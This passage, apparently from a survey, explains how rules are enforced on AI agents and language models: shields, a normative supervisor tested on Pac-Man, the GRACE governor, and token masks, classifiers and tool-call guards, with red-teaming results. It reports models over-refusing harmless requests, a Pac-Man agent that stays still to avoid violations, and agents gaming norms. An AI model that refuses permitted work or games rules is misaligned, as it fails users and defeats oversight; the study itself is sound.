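A robot that starts in an unmarked state will then never enter the water, whatever policy it has learned. But the proof is about a model of the quay, and it holds for the real quay only if the model includes everything that can happen there, such as skidding on ice, and the sensors measure the robot's position correctly. The proof also covers only what the designer specified. For example, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{water}$ does not forbid the robot from pushing a person into the water.

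A shield cannot enforce some duties by removing actions. For example, an agent never violates "eventually rescue anyone who falls in" at any particular moment, because it could still perform the rescue later. The designer has to add a deadline or train the agent to perform the rescue.

### A theorem prover in the control loop

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, point out that designers compute a shield before the agent starts work, which makes it awkward to change the rules later. They also doubt that linear temporal logic can properly express a duty that arises only when someone has violated another duty, such as the duty to apologise for breaking a promise. Their normative supervisor checks the rules at every step using defeasible deontic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion.

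*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) illustrates the need for such a logic with a traffic example. A car must not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right at one if this is safe. A human driver sees at once that the second rule is an exception to the first. A program must also be told that turning right counts as proceeding, and what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object. Norms that define what counts as what are called constitutive, and those that oblige, forbid or permit something are called regulative.

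One way to write down the example is:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_1&:\ \textit{red}\Rightarrow_O\neg\textit{proceed}\\
r_2&:\ \mathbf{O}(\neg\textit{proceed})\Rightarrow_O\neg\textit{right}\\
r_3&:\ \textit{red},\ \textit{safe}\leadsto_O\textit{right}\\
r_4&:\ \Rightarrow_C\textit{safe}\\
r_5&:\ \textit{close}\rightarrow_C\neg\textit{safe}
\end{aligned}$$

The subscript $O$ marks rules about what the car ought to do, and $C$ marks rules about what is the case. A double arrow marks a defeasible rule, which holds unless something blocks it. A single arrow marks a strict rule, which has no exceptions. The wavy arrow marks a defeater, which can block a defeasible conclusion but cannot prove anything. The logic uses defeaters to express permissions. The second rule extends the ban on proceeding to turning right, and a similar rule (not shown) extends it to driving straight on. The fact *close* means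 that the turn would bring the car within a metre of something.

At a red light with nothing nearby, the first rule forbids proceeding and the second would forbid turning right. But the car counts as safe by default, so the defeater blocks the second conclusion. If a cyclist is close, the fifth rule overrides the default, the defeater no longer applies, and the prohibition stands:

| Situation | Straight on | Turn right | Wait |
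|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, nothing close | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Red light, cyclist close | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Green light | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed SPINdle, a theorem prover for this logic, in the control loop of a trained agent. At each step, a translator turns the agent's state into facts and combines them with the norms. The prover works out which actions the norms forbid, the supervisor removes those, and the policy picks the remaining action with the highest $Q$. Unlike a shield, the supervisor doesn't need a model that predicts what will happen next, but without one it can't detect that an action will lead to a dead end.

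If every action violates something, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It assumes for each action $a$ in turn that the agent ought to do $a$, runs the prover, and counts how many norms applied and how many the assumption defeated:

$$\text{score}(a)=\#\text{applied}-\#\text{defeated}.$$

The agent takes the action with the highest score. This formula gives every norm the same weight so, other things being equal, an action that breaks two rules about lane markings scores lower than one that breaks a single rule against hitting pedestrians.

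### Vegan Pac-Man

Researchers have mostly tested the supervisor and competing methods on a modest problem, the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man scores points by eating food pellets in a maze and loses if a ghost catches him. After he eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" version forbids eating ghosts. In the maze that Neufeld and colleagues used, this lowers the maximum score from 2,170 to 1,370. In the "vegetarian" version, which protects only one of the two ghosts, the supervisor reached full compliance only after the team studied its log of violations and added more norms.

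Neufeld compared this kind of filtering with punishing violations during training. The punished agent learns two estimates at once, one for the game score and one for norm violations. Whenever the prover shows that an action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty that counts toward the violation estimate. This time the norm was a duty of benevolence. Constitutive norms specified that eating a ghost counts as eating a person, and that eating a person counts as not being benevolent. In practice the duty forbids the same thing as the vegan rule.

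Neufeld tested the agents over 1,000 games on a 5×3 grid with one ghost and over another 1,000 in a larger maze with two:

| Agent | Small grid: games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten | Large maze: games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5% | 442 | 851 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Filtered by the supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Punished during training | 82.0% | 434 | 142 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
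| Punished and filtered | 86.3% | 448 | 1 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

On the small grid, filtering stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play. Neufeld compares the filtered agent to a car that has to turn back at the gate of a private road because its route was planned without taking the rule into account. The punished agent learned to plan around the rule, but still ate 142 ghosts. Combining the methods worked best, and the one remaining violation was an accident in which Pac-Man collided with the ghost just as he ate the power pellet.

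In the large maze, filtering hurt performance much less. The filtered agent won as often as the ordinary one and scored 330 points less, about the value of the ghosts it left uneaten. So the collapse on the small grid shows that performance can collapse when a filter interferes with a learned plan, but not that it usually does. The filter also let through 43 violations, presumably because Pac-Man sometimes got trapped between two scared ghosts and had to eat one.

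Neufeld defined ethical policies as those that minimise expected penalties for violations, and proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies qualify. Doubling every penalty doubles every policy's total and leaves their order unchanged. However, the agent also has to combine its estimates of penalties and game score. One of Neufeld's methods adds them using a weight, which must be large enough for the norm to take priority, so the designer still faces the difficulty of choosing a number. The other method needs no weight because it uses the game score only to break ties between actions that are equally good under the norm. Both methods gave identical results on the small grid. In the large maze, the second method produced a Pac-Man that stayed at its starting point, where it couldn't violate any norm.

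Neither way of using the supervisor handles every kind of norm. Suppose a robot must deliver a medicine on time and, if it doesn't, must warn the patient. A robot that misses the deadline but gives the warning has done better than one that misses it and gives no warning. Neufeld's method punishes both equally, because the duty to deliver rules out every other action. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) later captured such fallback duties, along with exceptions and deadlines, by attaching penalties to rules in a form of temporal logic. Adding penalties therefore makes the weakness that the earlier work found in temporal logic less of an obstacle.

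The supervisor can also be built with more than one logic. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds it in answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and tests it on the same game. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) also uses answer set programming, and builds on the supervisor to explain an agent's behaviour as well as guide it.

### Governors that reason from ranked reasons

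The supervisor enforces a list of norms that someone has to write in advance. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a governor that starts with a few rules and gains more through correction. GRACE stands for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt". It wraps an existing agent, which could be a reinforcement learner or a language model, in three modules:

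$$\begin{aligned}
\Phi&=\text{MoralModule}(o)\\
a'&=\text{DecisionModule}(\Phi,o)\\
a&=\text{Guard}(a',\Phi,o)
\end{aligned}$$

The moral module uses an observation $o$ to derive a set $\Phi$ of permissible action types, such as "protect this information" or "report this risk". The decision-making module contains the original agent and proposes the concrete action $a'$ that best serves the agent's goal within $\Phi$. The guard blocks $a'$ if it does not belong to a permitted type. A moral advisor, who could be a human overseer or an expert committee, watches the result. An advisor who objects must state what the agent should have done and why.

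The moral module uses the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons. Each rule links a fact to a type of action that the fact favours, and a ranking settles some of the conflicts between rules. Jahn and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect sensitive information about a patient and a higher-ranked rule to follow a patient's explicit wishes.

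A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The moral module classifies the patient's location as sensitive, so it permits only actions that protect the location. The assistant can't tell the emergency services where the patient is, and it does nothing. The guard approves because doing nothing doesn't disclose the location. The moral advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, because that rule had caused the mistake.

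Next, the patient sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The duty to report now defeats the privacy rule, but it conflicts with the rule about the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked those two. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the risk or respecting the request. The decision-making module then chooses between them, perhaps based on how serious the danger is or which option better serves its therapeutic goal. If it chooses to call for help, the guard checks the number and can reject the call if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

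These cases illustrate the design, but Jahn and colleagues didn't run the assistant, and they say they don't endorse using immature AI for therapy. The first failure is slightly artificial, because the privacy rule would have let the assistant keep talking to the patient. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but give no measurements from either. They leave tests of the architecture's cost and reliability to future work.

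### What a prototype did on a bridge

Measurements exist for an earlier version of the design. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes this version, a "moral shield" that derives its restrictions from ranked reasons, and illustrates it with a small grid world in which an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and may fall into the water, and if the agent runs into someone on the bridge, it pushes them off. The agent has a reason not to push people and a reason to rescue them, and the two conflict when someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person.

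Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested a reinforcement learning agent that makes moral decisions based on reasons. The agent has separate neural networks for delivering packages, rescuing people and predicting whether a move will push someone off a bridge. The prediction network works as a shield. An automated "moral judge" corrected the agent's reasoning until it had learned the duties to rescue people and not to push them off the bridge, and ranked rescuing first.

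The agent delivered the package in all 1,000 test runs. Someone fell into the water in 631 runs, and the agent carried out a rescue in each. It also pushed people off the bridge in the 44 runs where its duties conflicted, exactly as its ranking required.

For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent on a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and pushes. That agent delivered every package, rescued someone in all 874 runs in which a person fell, and pushed nobody. The reason-based agent met fewer emergencies because it often finished its delivery before anyone fell in. The combined-reward agent had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also memorised where and when a person would fall in this particular world and went there to wait, so its good record partly reflects knowledge that would be useless elsewhere.

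The ranking doesn't account for probabilities. Dargasz also placed the reason-based agent in the conflict 1,000 times in a version of the world where a collision pushed the other person into the water half the time. When the drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step, the agent arrived in time in 761 runs and pushed someone into the water in 456. When that chance rose to 30%, it arrived in time in 413 runs and pushed someone into the water in 450. Dargasz argues that the ranking remains sound if the judge can't know these odds. In a real emergency, however, a rescuer often has some idea of the odds, which a fixed ranking can't use.

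### Whether to keep norms and goals apart

Jahn and colleagues object to "flattening", their term for compressing an agent's goals and norms into one policy. If a flattened agent does something wrong, it is hard to tell whether the agent misunderstood the norm, gave it too little weight or overlooked a fact. The people affected have no particular rule to challenge, and engineers have to test the whole agent instead of one part. In the therapy example, by contrast, the advisor could identify the missing rule and add it.

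The Pac-Man experiments give this argument some support. In the large maze, Neufeld added a rule that permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. The filtered agent ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The punished agent trained with the new rule but still avoided both, because its learned estimates used only the number of nearby ghosts and not their colour. When Neufeld gave it separate information about each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts but also 20 orange ones.

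Weights are also hard to set for all situations. Dargasz calculated how much weight the combined agent's moral rewards needed, relative to deliveries, for the best policy to put morality first. The required weight was 0.53 for runs from the usual starting position, but 3.56 across all possible positions. The higher figure came from a position next to the delivery point, where the agent had to turn back to rescue someone. A governor with a strict ranking does not need this calculation.

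Designers can keep the norms in a separate module, but the agent should probably learn its goals with that module switched on. In one of Dargasz's tests, a person stood still on the shorter of two bridges, blocking it. An agent trained with the shield took the other bridge and delivered all 1,000 packages without pushing anyone. An agent trained without the shield learned to use the blocked bridge. When Dargasz then switched the shield on, this agent kept trying to enter that bridge and delivered 0 of 1,000 packages. Pac-Man had the same problem on the small grid.

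The separation in GRACE is also incomplete because the ranking does not settle what the assistant should do when the patient asks it not to intervene. The answer to this moral question then depends on the module that pursues the assistant's goals. To prevent this, someone would have to supply a fuller ranking.

That is part of the wider problem that rules are never complete. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, observes that people often have to write norms by hand, and that finding all the exceptions, and the exceptions to the exceptions, can be harder still. GRACE addresses this by learning from corrections, but a correction comes after the mistake, and in the therapy case the mistake could be fatal. Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms much as agents game their rewards. For example, an agent that may use a bus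 lane only in an emergency might learn to cause emergencies. Adding exceptions to make a rule more sensible therefore also gives a learning agent more conditions to exploit.

*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) criticises governors for judging single actions or short plans, when many small deviations can add up to unacceptable behaviour. It proposes a filter that changes each action as little as possible while reducing a weighted sum of violations. The criticism doesn't apply to shields, because temporal logic describes whole sequences of events. The filter can also still allow violations, because it trades them off against staying close to the original action.

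Even complete rules, like those in Arkin's governor, would depend on accurate descriptions of the situation. At the red light, the system counts the car as safe unless it detects something close, so the car may turn right if its sensors miss the cyclist. A more cautious designer could require evidence that the way is clear, but the car would then wait whenever the sensor data were unclear. The therapy assistant likewise has to infer from a message whether harm is foreseeable before any rule about reporting it can apply.

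The norms also have to be translated into actions the agent can take. For Pac-Man, "eating a ghost" had to become separate rules for moving north, south, east or west and for stopping. Since Pac-Man can't know where a ghost will go next, Neufeld and colleagues treated any move that might lead to eating one as a violation. Baum and colleagues assumed that their agent already knew which movements count as a rescue or as waiting. In Dargasz's experiments, the judge and the agent were both given the duty not to push people, but in different forms. The judge's version required the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the agent's training penalised only actual pushes, so it walked onto the occupied bridge and avoided collisions. GRACE's guard would have to classify phone calls and sentences in a similar way, and Jahn and colleagues leave the choice of a formal language for describing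 these types of action to future work.

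## Rules and filters on the outputs of language and image models

At each step, Pac-Man had at most five actions to choose from. A language model has tens of thousands, because its actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its text. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything written so far. Software then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out:

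$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. For example, if a reply begins with "I" with probability 0.4, and "cannot" follows it with probability 0.5, then the reply begins with "I cannot" with probability 0.2.

Norms usually forbid a meaning, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, rather than specific tokens. The same meaning can be worded in many ways, so designers add constraints before, during and after the model produces its text.

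### Adding to the prompt

The earliest constraint changes $x$. A company can put a system prompt, instructions that users normally don't see, before the user's message. An image service can have a language model rewrite a request before the image model receives it, perhaps to remove a living person's name or to specify who should appear in the picture.

Instructions of this kind shift the probabilities of all the tokens that follow, but they don't reduce any to zero, so the model can still produce what the instructions forbid. They can also affect requests the designer never had in mind. After deliberate changes of roughly this sort, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers in 2024, and xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in 2025. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that accept audio, found that even ordinary system prompts influence how often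 a model refuses harmless requests.

### Masking tokens

Constrained decoding acts while the model is producing text. Before each token, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again. If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $F$ is the set of tokens forbidden at this step, the new probability is

$$p'(v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\notin F}p(u)} & \text{if } v\notin F\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } v\in F.\end{cases}$$

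Suppose a chatbot for children has written "That film was", and only four tokens can come next:

| Token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| damn | 0.30 | 0 |
| dull | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| fine | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.70, so the software divides each of their probabilities by 0.70. "Great" is still twice as likely as "dull". The new distribution is closer to the original than any other that excludes the forbidden token, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is $-\ln 0.70$, or about 0.36. If the permitted tokens had shared only 1% of the probability, the divergence would have been 4.6. The mask therefore changes the model's behaviour most where the model was most likely to break the rule.

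Masking is the smallest possible change for one token but not for a whole reply. A customer service model might open with "Your refund" 90% of the time and "Please call" 10% of the time. A rule forbids promising refunds, and 99% of the continuations of "Your refund" do. The mask doesn't block the opening, so 90% of replies still begin with "Your refund" and must then continue with something to which the model gave a very low probability. If the company instead discarded every reply that broke the rule and generated a new one, only about 8% of the remaining replies would begin that way, but each would take about nine attempts. The filtered Pac-Man had a similar problem on the small grid, where it kept following plans that it had learned without the rule.

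Masks work well for rules about form. If a field in a loan file must contain one of three codes, software can work out at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid code and block the rest. Masks work much less well for rules about meaning. A mask on the word "bomb" blocks "bath bomb" but allows a recipe for explosives that never uses the word.

### Classifiers and rare violations

To enforce rules about meaning, companies use classifiers, separate models that estimate how likely a text is to break a rule. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the request or the reply. An input classifier can block a request before the main model has produced anything. An output classifier checks the reply, either as the model generates it or once it is complete.

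Violations are rare among requests, as combatants were in the drone example, so false alarms can far outnumber correct blocks. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that break the rule, $d$ the share of those that the classifier detects, and $f$ the share of permitted requests that it blocks by mistake. For every violating request it catches, it blocks

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi\,d}$$

permitted ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 breaks the rule, the classifier detects 95% of violations, and its false-alarm rate is 0.5%. Out of a million requests, 100 break the rule and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 permitted requests, or roughly 50 for each violation caught. Perfect detection would barely improve this ratio. To get it down to one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

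Real violations can be rarer still. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.002% of them, or around five, contained requests that broke its election policies. At that rate, the imaginary classifier would block more than 250 permitted requests for each violation it caught.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

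The best-documented filters in use are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of the content to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the first version, which had an input classifier and an output classifier, on 5,000 conversations from the Claude.ai website. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

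Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced that compute overhead in three steps. The first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" that judges the reply together with the request, because a reply such as "about 40 millilitres" is meaningless without the question. This was more reliable but used 50% more compute than the previous generation.

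Next they built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm by the small classifier only triggers a second check, so its threshold can be low. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about $0.33+0.10\times 1=0.43$ units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

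The last step made the first stage almost free. As a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p_{\text{harm}}=\sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t+b).$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only the weighted sum. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated this at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also averaged the score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't stop a reply. When the probe's score is high enough, the system runs a separate classifier and combines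 the two scores.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures in red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Red-teamers are people a company asks to attack its own system. A failure counted as serious if a single method of attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

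The reduction in cost is large. If the 2025 figure of 23.7% still held for the previous generation, the final system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own version of the previous generation had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. There were also too few serious failures to rank the last three systems. At the two-stage cascade's failure rate, the red-teamers would have expected to find 1.7 failures in the final system, and they found one.

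The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the classifiers scored real conversations without blocking them. It includes any real violations that were flagged, but if only one request in 10,000 was a violation, at least four in five flagged requests were harmless. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the filter could flag a chemist's requests far more often than one time in 2,000.

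More capable models need better filters. By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

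### Classifiers that take the rule as input

An ordinary classifier has its rule built in, so a company that wants to forbid something new has to collect examples and retrain it. *LPG* (2026) notes that rules change faster than anyone can retrain. A policy-reading classifier receives the written rule along with the text it judges, so an operator can change the rule by editing a document. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such classifiers, lists ShieldLM as an early example and GPT-OSS-Safeguard and DynaGuard among its successors. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies the idea to images. Its classifier learns to tell safe images from unsafe ones only in the second stage of training, by reasoning about why an image breaks or obeys a given policy.

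These classifiers have to find the relevant clause in a document that may be long and apply it correctly. Some write out their reasoning first, which improves accuracy but made them more than ten times slower in *LPG*'s measurements. *LPG* compresses the reasoning into a few internal steps that the classifier does not write out, to try to keep most of the accuracy gain.

That saves time but leaves no record of the reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that a bare label doesn't show whether a classifier applied the policy correctly, and has its classifier write a rationale before each decision as an audit trail. This would help with Jahn and colleagues' complaint that people affected by a flattened agent have no particular rule to challenge. However, the rationale may not show how the classifier actually reached its decision. To create the training examples, *ConsisGuard* gave a teacher model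 the policy, the text and the correct decision, and asked it to justify that decision. A classifier trained on such examples learns to write justifications that fit its decisions.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

A language model that works as an agent can also send emails, run commands or delete files. It does so by writing a tool call, a short piece of text that names the tool and its inputs. A separate program, often called a harness, carries out the call. A check between the model and the harness is therefore in the same position as Arkin's governor, which sat between the controller and the actuators. GRACE's guard does the same job when it checks a phone number before the tool call is carried out.

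*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a check of this kind with editable policies. The policies form a tree with branches for areas such as privacy and cybersecurity. The guard searches the tree for the policy that applies, then classifies the text under it. On 7,033 test cases, it chose the right policy 93.10% of the time and gave the right safety label 93.72% of the time. Classification took 58 milliseconds on average, or 240 including the search. In an agent harness called Hermes, reviews took 1.33 seconds per task with its permission gate, compared with 4.80 seconds with a language model as the judge. The researchers observed no policy violations with either guard.

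False alarms add up over a long task. At the 0.5% rate from the earlier example, and assuming that errors are independent, the guard has a 10% chance of blocking at least one of an agent's 20 permitted calls. With 100 calls, the chance is 39%.

Some violations cannot be detected from any single tool call. An agent may be allowed to open a customer's file and to send emails, but not to email the file's contents to a stranger. *RePolicy* (2026) therefore judges an agent's whole trajectory, which includes the user's instructions, the tool calls and the tools' responses. Its guard first receives a short description of each policy's scope, selects the policy that seems to apply, retrieves the full text, and then outputs its reasoning and a label. By the time the trajectory is complete, however, the agent has already sent the email. To prevent the violation, an operator would have to run the guard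 before each call, on the trajectory so far plus the proposed call, which would require extra computing.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) provides a test for guards that match policies with trajectories. The test contains 59,997 pairs, about half of them violations, and scores both accuracy and delay. A guard that does well could still produce mostly false alarms in an office where almost every action is permitted, for the same reason as the classifier in the earlier example.

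### Norms in the weights

All these constraints leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Developers also train norms into the weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, they reward replies that people prefer, and the model learns to give refusals a higher probability when a request looks harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* measures this tendency by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals, such as "I cannot" and "It is not appropriate". (Constitutional AI, despite its name, is a method of this kind and has no separate classifier.)

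A trained refusal and a block by a filter can look the same to a user. A norm learned in training is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who downloads published weights gets it too. Such a norm is hard to edit, and the model follows it only with some probability. An operator can inspect, replace or switch off a filter without changing the model, but the filter covers only the ways of accessing the model on which someone has installed it.

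Before the 2024 US election, Proof News journalists tested chatbot companies' promises about voting information. They sent questions through the companies' application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to build products on a model. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two companies replied that the journalists had missed the safeguards because they used the API. Anthropic's Alex Sanderford said the company's election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that the company hoped to improve the API version later.

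This was a reasonable criticism of the test as a measure of the chatbot. It also meant that people who asked the same model about voting through another company's app might not have had the same protection. Anyone who says that a model has a safeguard therefore needs to specify the product.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal is the rejection of a request that the rules in fact allow. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured it together with the opposite error in 21 models with published weights. They ran the models without outer filters, so the refusals came from training. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of toxic prompts that it answers with unsafe content:

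$$\text{ORR}=P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{benign prompt}),\qquad \text{HCR}=P(\text{unsafe reply}\mid\text{toxic prompt}).$$

One of their four benchmarks, OR-Bench, consists largely of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Another, XSTest, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, judged the replies, although both were also among the 21 models under test. The judges largely agreed about over-refusal but often disagreed about whether a reply was harmful, so the second column of this table is less certain than the first:

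| Model, tested on OR-Bench | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across the 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a high refusal rate is not evidence that a model is safe. Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts but still gave unsafe replies to more than one in ten toxic ones. Llama-3-8B refused to help someone set up a website for debate about free speech, apparently because of how the request sounded.

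Despite the zero correlation, lowering any single classifier's threshold catches more violations but also blocks more permitted requests. But some models are better at telling the two apart and can make fewer errors of both kinds, as Qwen-2.5-7B did compared with Llama-3-8B.

These are fairly old and mostly small models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six newer ones, sending each 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites. Of these prompts, 5,914 were harmless and came from over-refusal benchmarks. The classic over-refusal suites were close to saturated, so they can no longer tell good models apart. The researchers also counted blocks by a provider's classifier separately from refusals by the model. Without this separation, an evaluation can't show whether a developer should retrain the model or adjust the filter.

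Progress on text has not fully carried over to audio. In *AOR-Bench*, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of harmless audio queries that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%. The average refusal rate fell for every model when the testers added a written description of the background, which suggests that the models had underused the context in the recording.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

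A filter can be accurate on average and still work badly for a minority. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers for toxic language flagged tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. A classifier may also learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse if the name appears in the training data mainly in insults.

Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar pattern in trained refusals. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.61% of harmless prompts overall. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused a prompt from a person who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the reply might be seen as discriminatory. Other groups got too little protection. Airavata produced unsafe content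 for 8.99% of the toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any of the 21 models.

Raw refusal rates can exaggerate such differences, because some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a benchmark. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating what the refusal rate for prompts about group $C$ would be if they had the same mix of benign and toxic prompts as the whole benchmark:

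$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refusal}\mid C)=\sum_{t\in\{\text{benign},\,\text{toxic}\}}P(\text{refusal}\mid C,t)\,P(t).$$

Suppose a model refuses 50% of the toxic prompts about a group and 5% of the benign ones. If 80% of the prompts about that group are toxic, the raw refusal rate is 41%. If only half of the prompts in the whole benchmark are toxic, adjusting for that overall share lowers the rate to 27.5%. In the actual data, the correction was much smaller, at most 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. The refusal rates for benign prompts don't need this correction because they already exclude toxic prompts.

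A filter with a low overall false-alarm rate can still fail a minority. If 10% of permitted messages are in a dialect with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the rate for all other messages is 0.3%, then out of 10,000 permitted messages the filter wrongly blocks 20 in the dialect and 27 others. Its overall false-alarm rate is 0.47%, slightly better than that of the classifier in the earlier example, but 43% of the wrongly blocked messages are in the dialect.

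The operator could retrain the filter on more examples of the dialect. Setting a higher threshold for messages in the dialect would be quicker, but the system would first have to detect it, and so sort its users by a proxy for race.

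## Adjusting a model's decisions to meet a fairness rule

A separate threshold for each group is also the usual way to make a scoring model's decisions meet a fairness rule. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants and approves everyone above a certain score. The bank can keep the scores and change only the rule that turns them into approvals. This is called post-processing, and it works even if the bank bought the model from a vendor and can't retrain it.

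Imagine 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B:

| Score | Share who would repay | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 50 | 20 |
| Middle | 60% | 30 | 40 |
| Low | 30% | 20 | 40 |

Applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups, but A has more high scorers. In total, 69 of A's applicants and 54 of B's would repay. If a repaid loan earns the bank €100 and a default costs it €250, the bank gains an average of €65 per high scorer and loses an average of €40 per middle scorer. It therefore approves only high scorers, accepting 45 of the 69 applicants in A who would repay (65%) but only 18 of the 54 in B (33%).

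### Three fairness rules

Let $\hat Y=1$ mean that the bank approves an applicant, $Y=1$ that the applicant would repay, and $G$ the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B).$$

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

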